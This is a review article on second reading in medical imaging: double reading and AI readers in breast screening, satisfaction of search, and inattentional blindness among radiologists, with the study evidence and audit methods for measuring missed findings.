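# When human readers and AI miss the same findings: second reading in radiology, pathology and screening

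## What a second reader is for and how it can fail

In second reading, two readers interpret the same medical image so that one can catch what the other overlooks. In most European breast screening programmes, two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Screening services and researchers are now trying out AI readers, either in place of one of the two people or alongside them. An AI reader is software that interprets an image and outputs marks, a score or a written report. A second reader, whether human or AI, helps only on cases the first reader gets wrong.

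Suppose a doctor orders a chest CT scan to check for a lung nodule, a small round spot that may be an early cancer. The radiologist finds one, measures it and recommends follow-up. The AI reader, given the same request, finds the same nodule and gives the same advice. The scan also shows that the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, has widened dangerously, but neither report mentions it. Both readers answered the doctor's question correctly and they agree, so comparing their reports would not reveal the missed finding.

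This patient is invented, but each half of the story has a real counterpart. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 scan descriptions, each with a nodule and one dangerous finding, such as a widened aorta or air trapped under pressure in the chest. The model GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and in practically all cases when asked for everything clinically significant. The test used text instead of images, and models differed a great deal. Claude Haiku 4.5 still mentioned the dangerous finding in 53% of cases when asked about the nodule.

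*Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT* looked back at 84 breast cancers that were visible on chest CT scans. The radiologists who first reported the scans had missed 64.3% of the cancers.

The clinical question is what the reader has to look for. In the example this is a nodule, so the nodule is the target finding. The widened aorta is a finding outside the question, which means a clinically important finding in the same image that nobody asked about. Which label a finding gets depends on the request, not the disease. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that a lung nodule is the target in a search for lung cancer but an incidental finding in an examination for pneumonia. Hospitals typically expect radiologists to report both kinds of finding, so a radiologist who leaves out the aorta has made an error, while an AI product that regulators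 cleared only for nodules has arguably done its job. In either case the report contains an omission, a finding that is present in the image but absent from the report.

### Counting what a screen finds and misses

Most of the evidence on second readers comes from breast screening, partly because missed cancers there are eventually found. Recalling a woman means calling her back for further tests. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen but before the next scheduled one, and a next-round cancer is one found at that next screen.

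Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, show an interval cancer of the kind that makes people want an AI reader. The original readers did not recall a 66-year-old woman, although an AI system outlined a spiky mass in her right breast. Four months later she found an unrelated lump, and the tests that followed found a 6 mm invasive cancer where the AI had outlined the mass.

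In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI on the stored images of 115,973 women from five UK screening services. Follow-up lasted 39 months, enough to cover the UK's three-year gap between screens. The AI columns below come from multiplying out the paper's published rates.

| Outcome within 39 months | Women | AI flagged | AI passed |
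|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at this screen | 876 | about 800 | about 76 |
| Interval cancer | 336 | 84 | 252 |
| Next-round cancer | 789 | about 198 | about 591 |
| No cancer | 113,972 | about 6,500 | about 107,500 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom a reader flags. The AI flagged about 1,082 of 2,001, or 54.1%, and the first human reader flagged 43.7%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom a reader does not flag, which was 94.3% for the AI and 95.2% for the first reader. The recall rate is the share of all screened women whom a reader flags, which was 6.5% for the AI and 5.5% for the first reader.

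Sensitivity depends heavily on which cancers are counted. Kelly and colleagues get 91.3% for the same AI on the same images when they count only the cancers found at the screen itself. That figure is useless for studying joint misses, the findings that both the human and the AI reader miss, because it leaves out the cancers that the human readers failed to find. Anyone judging a product needs to know how long the follow-up was to interpret its sensitivity.

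The two middle rows of the table contain the joint misses. Of the 1,125 women whose screening ended without a diagnosis but who were found to have cancer within the follow-up period, the AI did not flag about 843, or three quarters. This overstates the joint misses, since some of those tumours will have been invisible or absent at screening. The number of cancers the AI flagged also overstates how much it would help. It marked the exact lesion in only 58.1% of the interval cancers it flagged, and a radiologist who looks at the wrong spot may well dismiss the flag.

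Whether AI misses a cancer also depends partly on the operating point someone chooses, which is the score above which the software flags a case. Lowering this threshold reduces missed cancers but recalls more healthy women. Kelly and colleagues set their threshold using older data. When they tried the system at two services in 2023 and 2024, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, more than twice the human rate, until they adjusted the threshold.

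### One reader, two readers and an arbiter

One radiologist normally reads a screening mammogram in the United States. The standard in Europe is two, with a third if they disagree, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* make a conditional recommendation for double reading over single reading.

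*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study from the south of the Netherlands, found that adding a second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens and the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. That is 8 more cancers detected and 60 more recalls per 10,000 women screened. But earlier studies by Posso and colleagues, in a programme that settled disagreements by consensus and arbitration, found similar detection with one reader and with two.

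In an independent second read, which radiologists also call a blinded read, the second reader cannot see the first reader's opinion. Many services do not require this. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed 1.12 million screens from 43 English centres and classed 23 centres as unblinded, 14 as blinded and 6 as mixed. So "double reading" on a programme's website may mean two independent opinions, or a second opinion from a reader who could see the first.

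In arbitration, a further reader or a panel makes the final decision. Three of the five services in the study by Kelly and colleagues sent only disagreements to arbitration, while two sent every case that either reader had flagged. Arbitration can remove false alarms and recover a cancer that only one reader saw. Under both rules, however, nobody looks again at an examination that neither reader flagged, so arbitration cannot catch a cancer that both missed.

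### Where an AI reader can go

The least disruptive way to add AI is to show its output on the radiologist's screen. In concurrent reading, the radiologist sees the AI's marks and scores from the start, but only the radiologist decides. A US clinic where one radiologist reads each exam can add this without reorganising anything.

A more cautious design withholds the AI's output until the human readers have decided. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's output. If they decided against recall but the AI had flagged the case, two or three senior readers reviewed the mammogram with the AI's marked regions shown. This extra check saves no labour and is meant only to catch misses.

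The AI can instead replace one of the two people as an independent second reader. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies and found that this was the most common arrangement, usually with a human arbiter for disagreements. Some versions have no arbiter, and any woman whom either reader flags is recalled.

Finally, the AI can sort cases before anyone reads them. In MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial, examinations with the top risk score went to two radiologists and the rest to one. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, add that the radiologists looked first without the AI's marks and then with any it had made. MASAI therefore used the AI both to sort cases and to mark images. More aggressive schemes let the software clear low-risk examinations with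 no human reader.

Sossavi and colleagues found that cancer detection, averaged over these designs, was almost identical to that of ordinary double reading, with a risk ratio of 1.01. Two approaches can detect the same number of cancers but miss different ones, so this result is not evidence that the readers complement each other.

Official advice on double reading differs. As of July 2026, the European Commission's panel suggested double reading with AI support and suggested against single reading with AI support, rating the evidence for both as very low certainty. By contrast, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention*, new Italian guidance suggests that not every screening mammogram needs two radiologists.

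England's EDITH trial, which CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in November, is comparing three ways of reading scans. The trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists them: two human readers, as now; one human reader followed by an AI that looks for what the human missed; and an AI that assigns women to one or two human readers, who know its result. The trial is planned to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The main analysis covers cancers detected and women recalled. Data on interval cancers, which bear most directly on misses, will take more than three years of follow-up.

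### Why two readers miss the same thing

Joint misses have three sources, and each needs a different remedy.

Some tumours are hard for anyone to see because they are tiny or faint, or because dense tissue hides them. In the chest CT study, radiologists were more likely to miss breast lesions that were under 9 mm or took up little contrast dye. A second reader of the same image has the same poor evidence. An AI may still pick up some of what people cannot, as it did with a quarter of the interval cancers in the UK data, but finding the rest requires a sharper image, an earlier scan for comparison, or another kind of examination. For women with dense breasts, for example, the European Commission's panel suggests adding tomosynthesis, which images the breast in layers.

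Other findings, such as the widened aorta, are visible but missed because both readers had the same narrow question. A third reader given the same request would probably produce another report about the nodule. Finding the nodule may itself make the aorta easier to miss, since detecting one abnormality lowers a reader's chance of detecting the next, an effect radiologists call satisfaction of search. The remedy is for one reader to work from a wider question. When Shin gave nodule-only reports to a second model with an open instruction to look for critical omissions, the second model recovered the missing finding in all 24 test descriptions and raised a false alert in 3 of 24 that had nothing to find.

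We can learn little about this problem from breast screening, because both readers of a mammogram look for breast cancer and the studies count breast cancers. A hospital that wants an AI reader for chest CT can borrow the methods of the screening trials, but the trials' results cover only target findings.

The last source is influence, where one reader sees the other's result and goes along with it. Radiologists call this alliterative error. Conti and colleagues give a hypothetical example with AI, in which the software marks nothing on a mammogram during a busy session, the radiologist signs it off quickly, and a small mass goes unreported. The evidence from pairs of human readers is mixed. Cooper and colleagues found that second readers were more likely to agree with a recall when they could see it. At a woman's first screen, the probability of agreement was 74.7% when the first reader's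 opinion was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. But when the first reader had not recalled the woman, the second reader's probability of recalling her was 2.3% either way.

So in that data, readers copied each other's decisions to recall a woman but not decisions against recall. One likely reason is that readers pass about 95% of women, so seeing "no recall" tells the second reader almost nothing new. But Cooper and colleagues cite an earlier Dutch study of a programme without arbitration, in which sensitivity was 83% with blinded double reading and 76% without blinding. Where the other result's influence on the second reader is the cause of a failure, the remedy is to hide that result until the second reader has recorded an opinion.

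These remedies do not substitute for one another. Hiding the AI's output will not help readers notice the aorta if both are still asked to look only for the nodule, and asking a wider question will not reveal a barely visible tumour. A single miss can also have more than one cause. When three radiologists re-read the chest CTs knowing that the patients had breast cancer, they were 81% to 90% accurate, so difficulty cannot explain most of the original misses. But the re-read probably overstates how much a wider question would help, because knowing that a cancer exists is a much stronger hint than being asked to report everything. A fairer test would mix the missed cases with normal ones and have new readers review them with one change at a time, such as asking a wider question in one round and hiding the other reader's result in another.

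## Find out what readers miss after a first finding

Radiologists have worried about satisfaction of search since the 1960s. Tuddenham, in a 1962 paper, and Smith, in a 1967 book on error in radiology, thought that readers who find something that explains the image feel finished and stop looking too soon. The name implies this explanation, which may be wrong. Psychologists, who took up the problem around 2010, often call the errors "subsequent search misses" to avoid assuming a cause.

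*From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the work of both fields and cites an estimate that these errors make up as much as a third of certain kinds of reading error. A second human reader may protect against them less than hoped, because two people looking at the same image will usually notice the same obvious lesion first, and both are then more likely to miss a fainter one.

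### The same radiograph with and without a nodule

Nobody tested the idea in a laboratory for nearly 30 years. A fair comparison is hard to arrange, because patients with two abnormalities differ from patients with one. If radiologists miss many second lesions, those lesions may simply be fainter. Kevin Berbaum's group at the University of Iowa got round this by changing one thing in each image. The method of Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, had four steps:

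1. They collected chest radiographs, some with a real abnormality (the original lesion).
2. They made a second version of each image and added a simulated lung nodule, placed so that it did not overlap the original lesion.
3. Readers looked at both versions, reported any abnormalities and rated how confident they were.
4. The researchers ignored every response about the nodule and scored only the original lesion.

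The original lesion is identical in the two versions, so any change in its detection must come from the nodule. Berbaum used nodules because they were among the few abnormalities that anyone could fake convincingly on a chest film.

The score was the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is the chance that a reader is more confident of an abnormality in a random image that has one than in a random image that has none. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. Readers were less accurate on the original lesions when the nodule was present.

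In *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, Samuel and colleagues (1995) showed eight radiologists a similar mix of images. The original abnormalities made the nodules harder to detect, but not the reverse. The researchers concluded that obvious abnormalities draw attention away from subtle ones. So a hospital that cares about lung nodules should not assume that its readers will find the nodule first.

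The effect also seems to have changed over the years. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) had 20 radiologists read 64 digital chest images with and without an added nodule. This time the nodule did not reduce accuracy, but it made the radiologists more reluctant to report anything else. *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern. Adding a nodule lowered the rate of correct reports of the other abnormalities from 0.39 to 0.33 and the rate of false reports from 0.10 to 0.05.

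A reader who reports fewer real lesions and fewer false ones has become more cautious about reporting, rather than less able to see lesions. When Berbaum's group went back to their older data, they found some of this caution as well as a real loss of accuracy. They could not explain the change. Whether the radiologist missed a lesion or saw it and left it out makes no difference to the patient, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to fix the problem, and a count of misses alone cannot separate the two.

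### Three explanations

The original theory, early stopping, is that readers end their search too soon after a first finding. There are now two alternatives. One is perceptual set, a bias towards similar targets, in which a reader who has found a nodule is primed for more nodules and misses a fracture. The other is depleted attention, in which the reader is still using attention and working memory on the first lesion and has less of both for the next.

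Berbaum's group timed readers to test whether they stop searching early after a first finding. In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) report that their ten readers typically spent 46 seconds on an image, finding the nodule at 18 seconds and the original lesion at 25. Total search time was the same whether an image had two lesions, one or none. This seemed to count against early stopping, because readers who stop early should finish sooner. Samuel and colleagues did find shorter readings when there were two abnormalities, but they set a 30-second limit and their radiologists ran out of time on more than 80% of images, so the difference is hard to interpret.

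Eye tracking gives a more direct test. Researchers use it to sort misses into three kinds:

- **Search error:** the reader's eyes never land on the lesion.
- **Recognition error:** the reader looks at the lesion, but too briefly to recognise it.
- **Decision error:** the reader looks long enough to identify the lesion and then dismisses it.

The distinction between recognition and decision errors is approximate. Researchers usually separate them with a single cutoff for viewing time, although some lesions take longer to recognise than others.

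In chest radiographs, readers look at most of the lesions they miss, so most misses are not the search errors we would expect if early stopping were the main cause. Samuel's radiologists had looked at about 90% of the lesions they missed. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998) tracked the eyes of 20 radiologists and found that they spent about as long looking at missed lesions when a nodule was present (7.8 seconds) as when it was absent (7.5 seconds). In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2000) asked 20 readers to say aloud what they were looking at. Most of the remaining errors were failures to recognise the lesion, and in fewer cases the reader considered the lesion and ruled it out.

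This evidence comes from single flat images and may not carry over to CT, where the reader scrolls through a stack of slices. Drew, Vo and colleagues (2011), in *Searching in Three Dimensions*, found that radiologists reading chest CTs often missed lesions because they never looked at them. Drew and colleagues suggest that a reader who pauses on a slice may overestimate how much of it they have searched.

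The best support for a bias towards similar targets comes from simulated airport baggage searches with nearly 100 kinds of target. People missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first, and fewest when the two were identical. But they still missed some identical targets, so dissimilarity cannot explain every miss.

Whether a second lesion resembles the first may matter even less to trained readers. In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) put simulated masses and calcifications (small calcium deposits) into computer-generated breast images. The 34 experienced readers and 42 students found 52.2% of lesions that were alone in the image and 29.6% of second lesions. The students found 36.7% of second lesions that matched the first and 18.9% of those that did not. The experienced readers found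 29.4% and 29.8%, respectively, although they found matching lesions faster. These results call for caution because the experienced readers did no better than the students overall, which suggests that reading the artificial images drew little on their training.

The evidence for depleted attention is mixed. In simple laboratory displays, where people search for the letter T among Ls, they are more likely to miss a second target if their eyes land on it within about half a second of landing on the first. Clutter around a second target also makes people miss it, though the same clutter around a lone target does not. Both results are consistent with the first target using up attention. But Gorbunova, Kozlov and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search*, gave people an extra memory task during the search. If a shortage of working memory caused the misses,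 the extra task should have increased them, and in three experiments it did not.

Adamo and colleagues try to combine these accounts in their 2021 review. They propose that the searcher holds the first target in mind as a template. This template takes up memory, pulls attention towards similar things and fades with time. They describe the theory as largely untested, and the experienced readers' results on the virtual mammograms only partly fit it.

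### The 2026 experiment that found early stopping

*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, August 2026) presented new evidence for early stopping, which had become the least popular explanation. To create a task as visually difficult as reading a medical image but possible for untrained people, the researchers hid faint, semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. Each scene had no face, one face or two. In the scenes with two, one was fairly obvious and the other well camouflaged. As in Berbaum's design, the same camouflaged face appeared alone in one version of a scene and with an obvious face in another, and each participant saw only one version. Participants clicked on every face they found, answered a few questions about it and then decided when to move on. They had an average of 30 seconds per scene.

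Sixty members of the public took part online, and 18 radiologists did a shorter version at a congress in Vienna.

| | Public | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Faint face found when alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Faint face found when an obvious face was present | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Time before giving up, lone faint face missed | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
| Time before giving up, obvious face found and faint face missed | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

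The search times for the public exclude the time they spent answering questions about a face. A programming error meant this time couldn't be subtracted for the radiologists, so their 21.2 seconds includes it. Their true search time was probably closer to 17.5 seconds.

Participants who had found the obvious face stopped searching sooner, and those who stopped soonest tended to show the largest drop in detection. The correlation was −0.32, so differences in stopping time account for about a tenth of the variation between people in the size of that drop. Hollingworth and colleagues call early stopping a substantial cause and accept that the other two explanations may also contribute.

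The older studies missed it because they measured total reading time, which, as Hollingworth and colleagues point out, includes the time a radiologist spends examining and reporting the first lesion. Someone who spends ten seconds on a nodule and then cuts ten seconds from the rest of the search will finish at the usual time. In a CT experiment that Berbaum's group published in 2013, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule and 12 seconds less on all the others, so total reading time barely changed.

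This largely discounts the 1991 timing result as evidence against early stopping. The eye-tracking evidence still stands, because radiologists who looked at a lesion for more than seven seconds and still missed it did not miss it by ending their search too early. Taking the two sets of results together, I think the type of image most likely determines which error does more harm. Early stopping is probably worse in a CT with hundreds of slices, and failure to recognise what is in view is probably worse on a single chest film.

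The forest task also differs from clinical work in a way that could exaggerate early stopping. Four scenes in five contained at least one face, but only one in five contained two, so participants had good reason to keep looking until they found a face and less reason to continue afterwards. In a screening programme, nearly every image is normal, so a reader who has found nothing has much less reason to keep looking.

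### How the calculation can inflate the effect

Berbaum's group scored the original lesion whether the reader found it before or after the nodule. To isolate what happens after a first find, many psychologists later kept only the trials in which people found the obvious target first. Selecting trials this way creates an apparent effect even when there is no real one.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 images, each with an obvious nodule and a faint fracture. She always finds the nodule. She finds the fracture in 60 images, as many as she would without the nodule, so the nodule has no effect on her detection rate. In 20 of those 60, she sees the fracture first. An analyst who wants to count only fractures found second excludes those 20 images. The radiologist found the fracture in 40 of the remaining 80, or 50%. The analyst compares this with 60% for images without a nodule and reports a ten-point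 drop.

The analyst has excluded 20 successes and no failures. The fractures a reader spots before an obvious nodule are mostly easy ones, so the remaining images are harder than average.

One attempted repair was to compare each second target with the same target alone in an otherwise identical image. This deals with fractures that are always hard to see. It does not deal with luck, such as where the reader's eyes happen to start or whether her attention drifts. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, took a different route and calculated what the biased figure would be if the first find did no harm. Let *a* be the normal detection rate for the fracture, and *s* the share of double finds in which the fracture came second. The expected rate is then

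*a* × *s* / (*a* × *s* + 1 − *a*)

In the example, *a* is 0.6 and *s* is 40/60, which gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4), or 50%. The radiologist also scored 50%, so there is no effect.

Adamo and colleagues' review uses one set of data, from a search for Ts among Ls, to show how much the choice of method matters. The effect size here is Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by its spread.

| Two-target trials kept | Compared with | Effect size |
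|---|---|---|
| Obvious target found, in either order | Faint target alone | 0.93 |
| Obvious target found first | Faint target alone | 1.63 |
| Obvious target found first | Faint target alone in matching displays | 1.50 |
| Obvious target found first | Becker's expected rate | 0.95 |

The oldest method, in the top row, gives almost the same answer as Becker's correction because it never discarded the easy finds. The effect is still large in these data, but in two of Becker and colleagues' own data sets, the correction reduced a modest effect so that it was no longer statistically significant. The virtual mammogram study used matching images, so its gap of 22.6 percentage points is probably too wide. The 2026 result holds up better. The public found 46.2% of faint faces after an obvious one, compared with the 55.4% expected after the correction. The radiologists found 47.4%, compared with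 an expected 66.3%.

Berbaum's radiograph experiments avoid this bias, but they cannot separate the harm caused by finding the nodule from any harm caused by its mere presence.

### What has been tried against it

Tuddenham suggested that radiologists search in a fixed order instead of letting their eyes roam. The remedy that came closest to working was the spoken search in Berbaum's 2000 experiment. When readers described aloud where they were looking, the nodule no longer reduced the area under the ROC curve, though a finer analysis still showed a smaller effect. Berbaum's group thought that talking had made the readers more deliberate, and that each had perhaps developed an informal checklist.

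*Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (2006) tested a checklist and found that it did not help. Readers had to look away from the image to use it, which could have distorted the result. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues avoided that problem in *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities* (2016) by having 20 radiologists work through a checklist aloud, but a nodule in the image still made them reluctant to report other abnormalities. Checklists may be useful for teaching students to search in an orderly way, but a department should not rely on one to prevent these misses.

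Making part of the anatomy clearer can lead radiologists to miss abnormalities elsewhere. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1996) note in *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen* that when contrast material makes the bowel stand out on an abdominal X-ray, radiologists report fewer abnormalities outside the bowel, including fewer of those visible without contrast. An earlier study by the same group suggested that the bright areas draw attention away from the rest of the image.

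The 2007 experiment by Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* bears most directly on AI readers. They simulated a perfect nodule detector, which always marked the added nodule and never marked anything else. The 16 readers reported more nodules than readers in an earlier experiment without marks. But adding the nodule still lowered accuracy for the other abnormalities, from 0.68 to 0.65, and the size of this effect was not detectably different from that in the earlier experiment. The readers may also have become stricter about reporting anything else, although that result was borderline. A tool that marks only nodules doesn't help readers find the fracture, however good it is at nodules. The experiment did not test what would happen if the software marked the fracture as well.

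Removing the first target from view works best, at least in experiments where people search for Ts and Ls. People miss fewer second targets if the first disappears once they have clicked on it. In another experiment, the researchers ended the search at the first find and later showed the same display without that target. People then found the remaining target as often as if it had been the only one from the start. A clinical version might mask the first reader's finding before the second reader opens the image. Adamo and colleagues' review lists such masking among the experiments that still need doing. However, the mask could cover a second lesion, and radiologists often need one finding to make sense of another.

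### What an auditor should collect

For each kind of lesion that matters, an auditor needs separate detection rates for when it appears alone and when it appears alongside another lesion, because an overall miss rate combines the two cases.

Berbaum's design is still the best way to get both. The auditor takes scans with, say, a widened aorta, adds a simulated nodule to a copy of each, and either shows each reader only one of the two versions or leaves a long gap between them. Some scans should have a normal aorta, with and without the nodule, because otherwise the auditor can't count false reports. The clinical question must be the same throughout. If one version comes with a request to look for nodules and the other with an open request, the comparison also measures inattentional blindness, in which a reader focused on one task misses something visible, whether or not they have already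 found anything.

For every reading, the auditor should record:

- whether the reader reported each lesion, and with what confidence;
- any abnormality the reader reported that was not there;
- which lesion the reader found first;
- how long the reader went on searching after finishing with the first lesion.

Suppose readers report 45 of 50 widened aortas (90%) when the aorta is the only problem, but 35 of 50 (70%) when there is also a nodule. If false reports of a widened aorta have fallen too, the readers have probably become more cautious, and the department should look at what they think is worth reporting. If false reports have stayed level, the readers are failing to see or recognise the widening. In that case, a short search after finding the nodule suggests that they stopped too early, and a search of normal length suggests that they didn't recognise the widening. The auditor should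 also compare detection of nodules with and without a widened aorta, since Samuel's radiologists missed the nodules.

A department that cannot make simulated images can compare routine reports against a later expert review, matching lesions by type, size and visibility. This evidence is weaker than evidence from simulated images, because patients with two abnormalities may have scans that are harder to read. Routine reports also rarely show which lesion the radiologist found first, so the auditor should count every detection regardless of order.

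## Find out what the clinical question hides from human readers

Inattentional blindness can cause a reader who has found nothing else to miss a widened aorta if the request was about nodules, because the clinical question narrows the reader's attention before the scan is open. Satisfaction of search, by contrast, occurs only after a first finding. Masking that finding might help against satisfaction of search, but it doesn't help a reader who wasn't looking for aortic abnormalities.

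### The gorilla and the breast cancer

In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules, with about ten nodules in each scan. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 (83%) did not notice it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of 14 papers by Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), reports that eye tracking showed more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

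The gorilla experiment may not tell us much about disease, because radiologists don't have to report gorillas. *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested findings that they do have to report. Fifty radiologists, about half of them still in training, clicked on every nodule of at least 3 mm in a series of chest CTs. The last scan also showed enlarged lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across, visible on 17 of the 66 slices. Afterwards the researchers asked whether the radiologists had noticed anything else, and then asked directly about breast cancer and enlarged lymph nodes. Even then, 33 of the 50 (66%) reported no sign of breast cancer and 15 (30%) reported no enlarged nodes.

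The researchers then gave the same scan to 30 other radiologists, with a checklist of findings that included a breast mass and enlarged lymph nodes. Only one missed the mass and three missed the nodes. Nobody ticked either finding on a normal scan.

The list was broader than the instruction to "mark the nodules", but it also included the answer, so an open-ended request would probably catch fewer of the missed findings. The second group also worked online, read only two scans and did not have to mark nodules one by one.

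Satisfaction of search may have contributed, because the scan with the breast mass contained 11 nodules. But 29 of the 30 radiologists with the list also reported nodules, and nearly all of them still found the mass, so seeing a nodule cannot explain most of the misses.

Location probably mattered. The mass lay outside the chest wall, while the lymph nodes were inside it, closer to where the radiologists were searching. Those who missed the mass had looked at it for half a second on average, compared with 2.3 seconds for those who found it. The gorilla was in the lung, where radiologists were already looking. A narrow question can therefore keep a reader's eyes away from a finding, or lead the reader to disregard something they have looked at.

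People miss more unexpected things when their task is harder, at least away from the centre of attention. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which 73 surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation. A stray swab at the edge of the picture was noticed by 47% of those who simply watched and 8% of those who had to count instrument movements. About 90% of each group noticed a stray suture in the centre.

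### When a narrower focus did no measurable harm

Another experiment in the same review found no such drawback. Researchers told 18 participants that a set of abdominal CTs came from liver donors, and told another 19 that they came from kidney donors. Both groups searched the named organ more thoroughly, but they found abnormalities in the other organ about as often. Overall, they found 44% of the abnormalities.

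With 37 readers, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The instructions may also explain the result. These readers had to report any region that concerned them, and the organ was only a hint about where to look. The radiologists in the breast cancer study had to mark only nodules. A department should check which set of instructions its own requests resemble.

Hults and colleagues doubt that many of the medical studies measure inattentional blindness. Their strict definition requires the item to be entirely unexpected, but radiologists know that incidental findings occur and probably keep some attention free for them. A miss could then be an ordinary failure to divide attention between two tasks.

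The distinction affects which remedy to choose. Some people are reliably better than others at dividing attention, so selection or training might help. But tests of cognitive ability barely predict who will notice something truly unexpected. For those misses, Hults and colleagues suggest another review by someone with a different goal, which supports giving a second reader a different question.

### Misses in routine work

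Garg, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Inattentional blindness to DWI lesions in spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage*, studied MRI scans of 121 patients with bleeding in the brain. After three-way adjudication, they counted 60 patients who also had lesions on diffusion-weighted imaging, a type of MRI that reveals recent damage from poor blood flow. In routine reporting, neuroradiologists found lesions in 65% of these 60 patients. Two neuroradiologists who were told to look for lesions found them in 98% and 87%.

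Inattentional blindness is only one explanation for this gap. The bleed is a striking first finding, so satisfaction of search could produce the same result. A radiologist might also see a small lesion but leave it out of the report because the bleed seems far more important.

Whatever the cause, an open-ended request for "everything" may recover much less than naming the finding does. A routine report is already supposed to cover anything important, yet these reports left out lesions in 21 of the 60 patients.

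Hults and colleagues also cite a case from an eye hospital, where a request asked for melanoma to be ruled out in a patient with a dark spot on the eye. The spot was a metal fragment. Iron from it had made the iris of that eye darker than the other, a sign of iron poisoning, which can lead to blindness. Eleven of 12 ophthalmologists missed the sign. No comparison group examined the patient with an open question, so we cannot tell how many would have missed it without the request about melanoma.

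### Experience is weak protection

Senior radiologists may be no better than others at catching findings outside the clinical question. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists who missed the breast mass had as much experience as those who found it, about 12 years since medical school, and chest specialists did no better than the rest.

Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, pooled 14 samples with 1,153 people, including radiologists, police officers and basketball players. Overall, 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected item. The odds of noticing it were 1.33 times as high for experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 2.28, so the data are consistent with anything from a small disadvantage to a large benefit from expertise. Expertise did not clearly help more when the item was relevant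 to the experts' work.

Experts may even be more likely than novices to miss something unexpected when it resembles what they have learned to ignore. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) blended a large gorilla into a fingerprint so that it looked like the effect of uneven pressure. Two of 20 fingerprint analysts noticed it, compared with 9 of 20 novices, although the analysts were much better at matching prints. When a small gorilla was placed at the edge of the print, 6 of 20 analysts and 4 of 20 novices noticed it. The novices' advantage with the large gorilla is tentative, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only people who mentioned the gorilla without prompting.

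### Reporting every liver lesion or only the suspicious ones

A narrow request can also affect how well readers detect the finding it names. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* (Yoon, Kang and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists read CT scans of 277 patients with colorectal cancer. The scans showed 989 liver lesions. Of these, 324 were metastases, meaning that the cancer had spread, and most of the others were harmless cysts.

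Each radiologist read the scans in four sessions, four to eight weeks apart. In two sessions they reported every lesion and scored how likely it was to be a metastasis. In the other two they reported only lesions they suspected were metastases. They did each task once without AI and once with it. The AI marked any liver lesion it found, whether or not it looked like cancer.

| | Every lesion, no AI | Every lesion, with AI | Suspicious only, no AI | Suspicious only, with AI |
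|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastases called as such | 68.0% | 67.8% | 62.5% | 66.8% |
| Other lesions not called metastases | 82.8% | 83.9% | 89.8% | 89.6% |
| Median reading time | 38 s | 30 s | 18 s | 17 s |

Without AI, the narrower request led the average radiologist to call about 18 fewer of the 324 metastases and make about 47 fewer false calls among the other 665 lesions. With AI, the average radiologist regained 14 of the 18 metastases and made fewer than two extra false calls.

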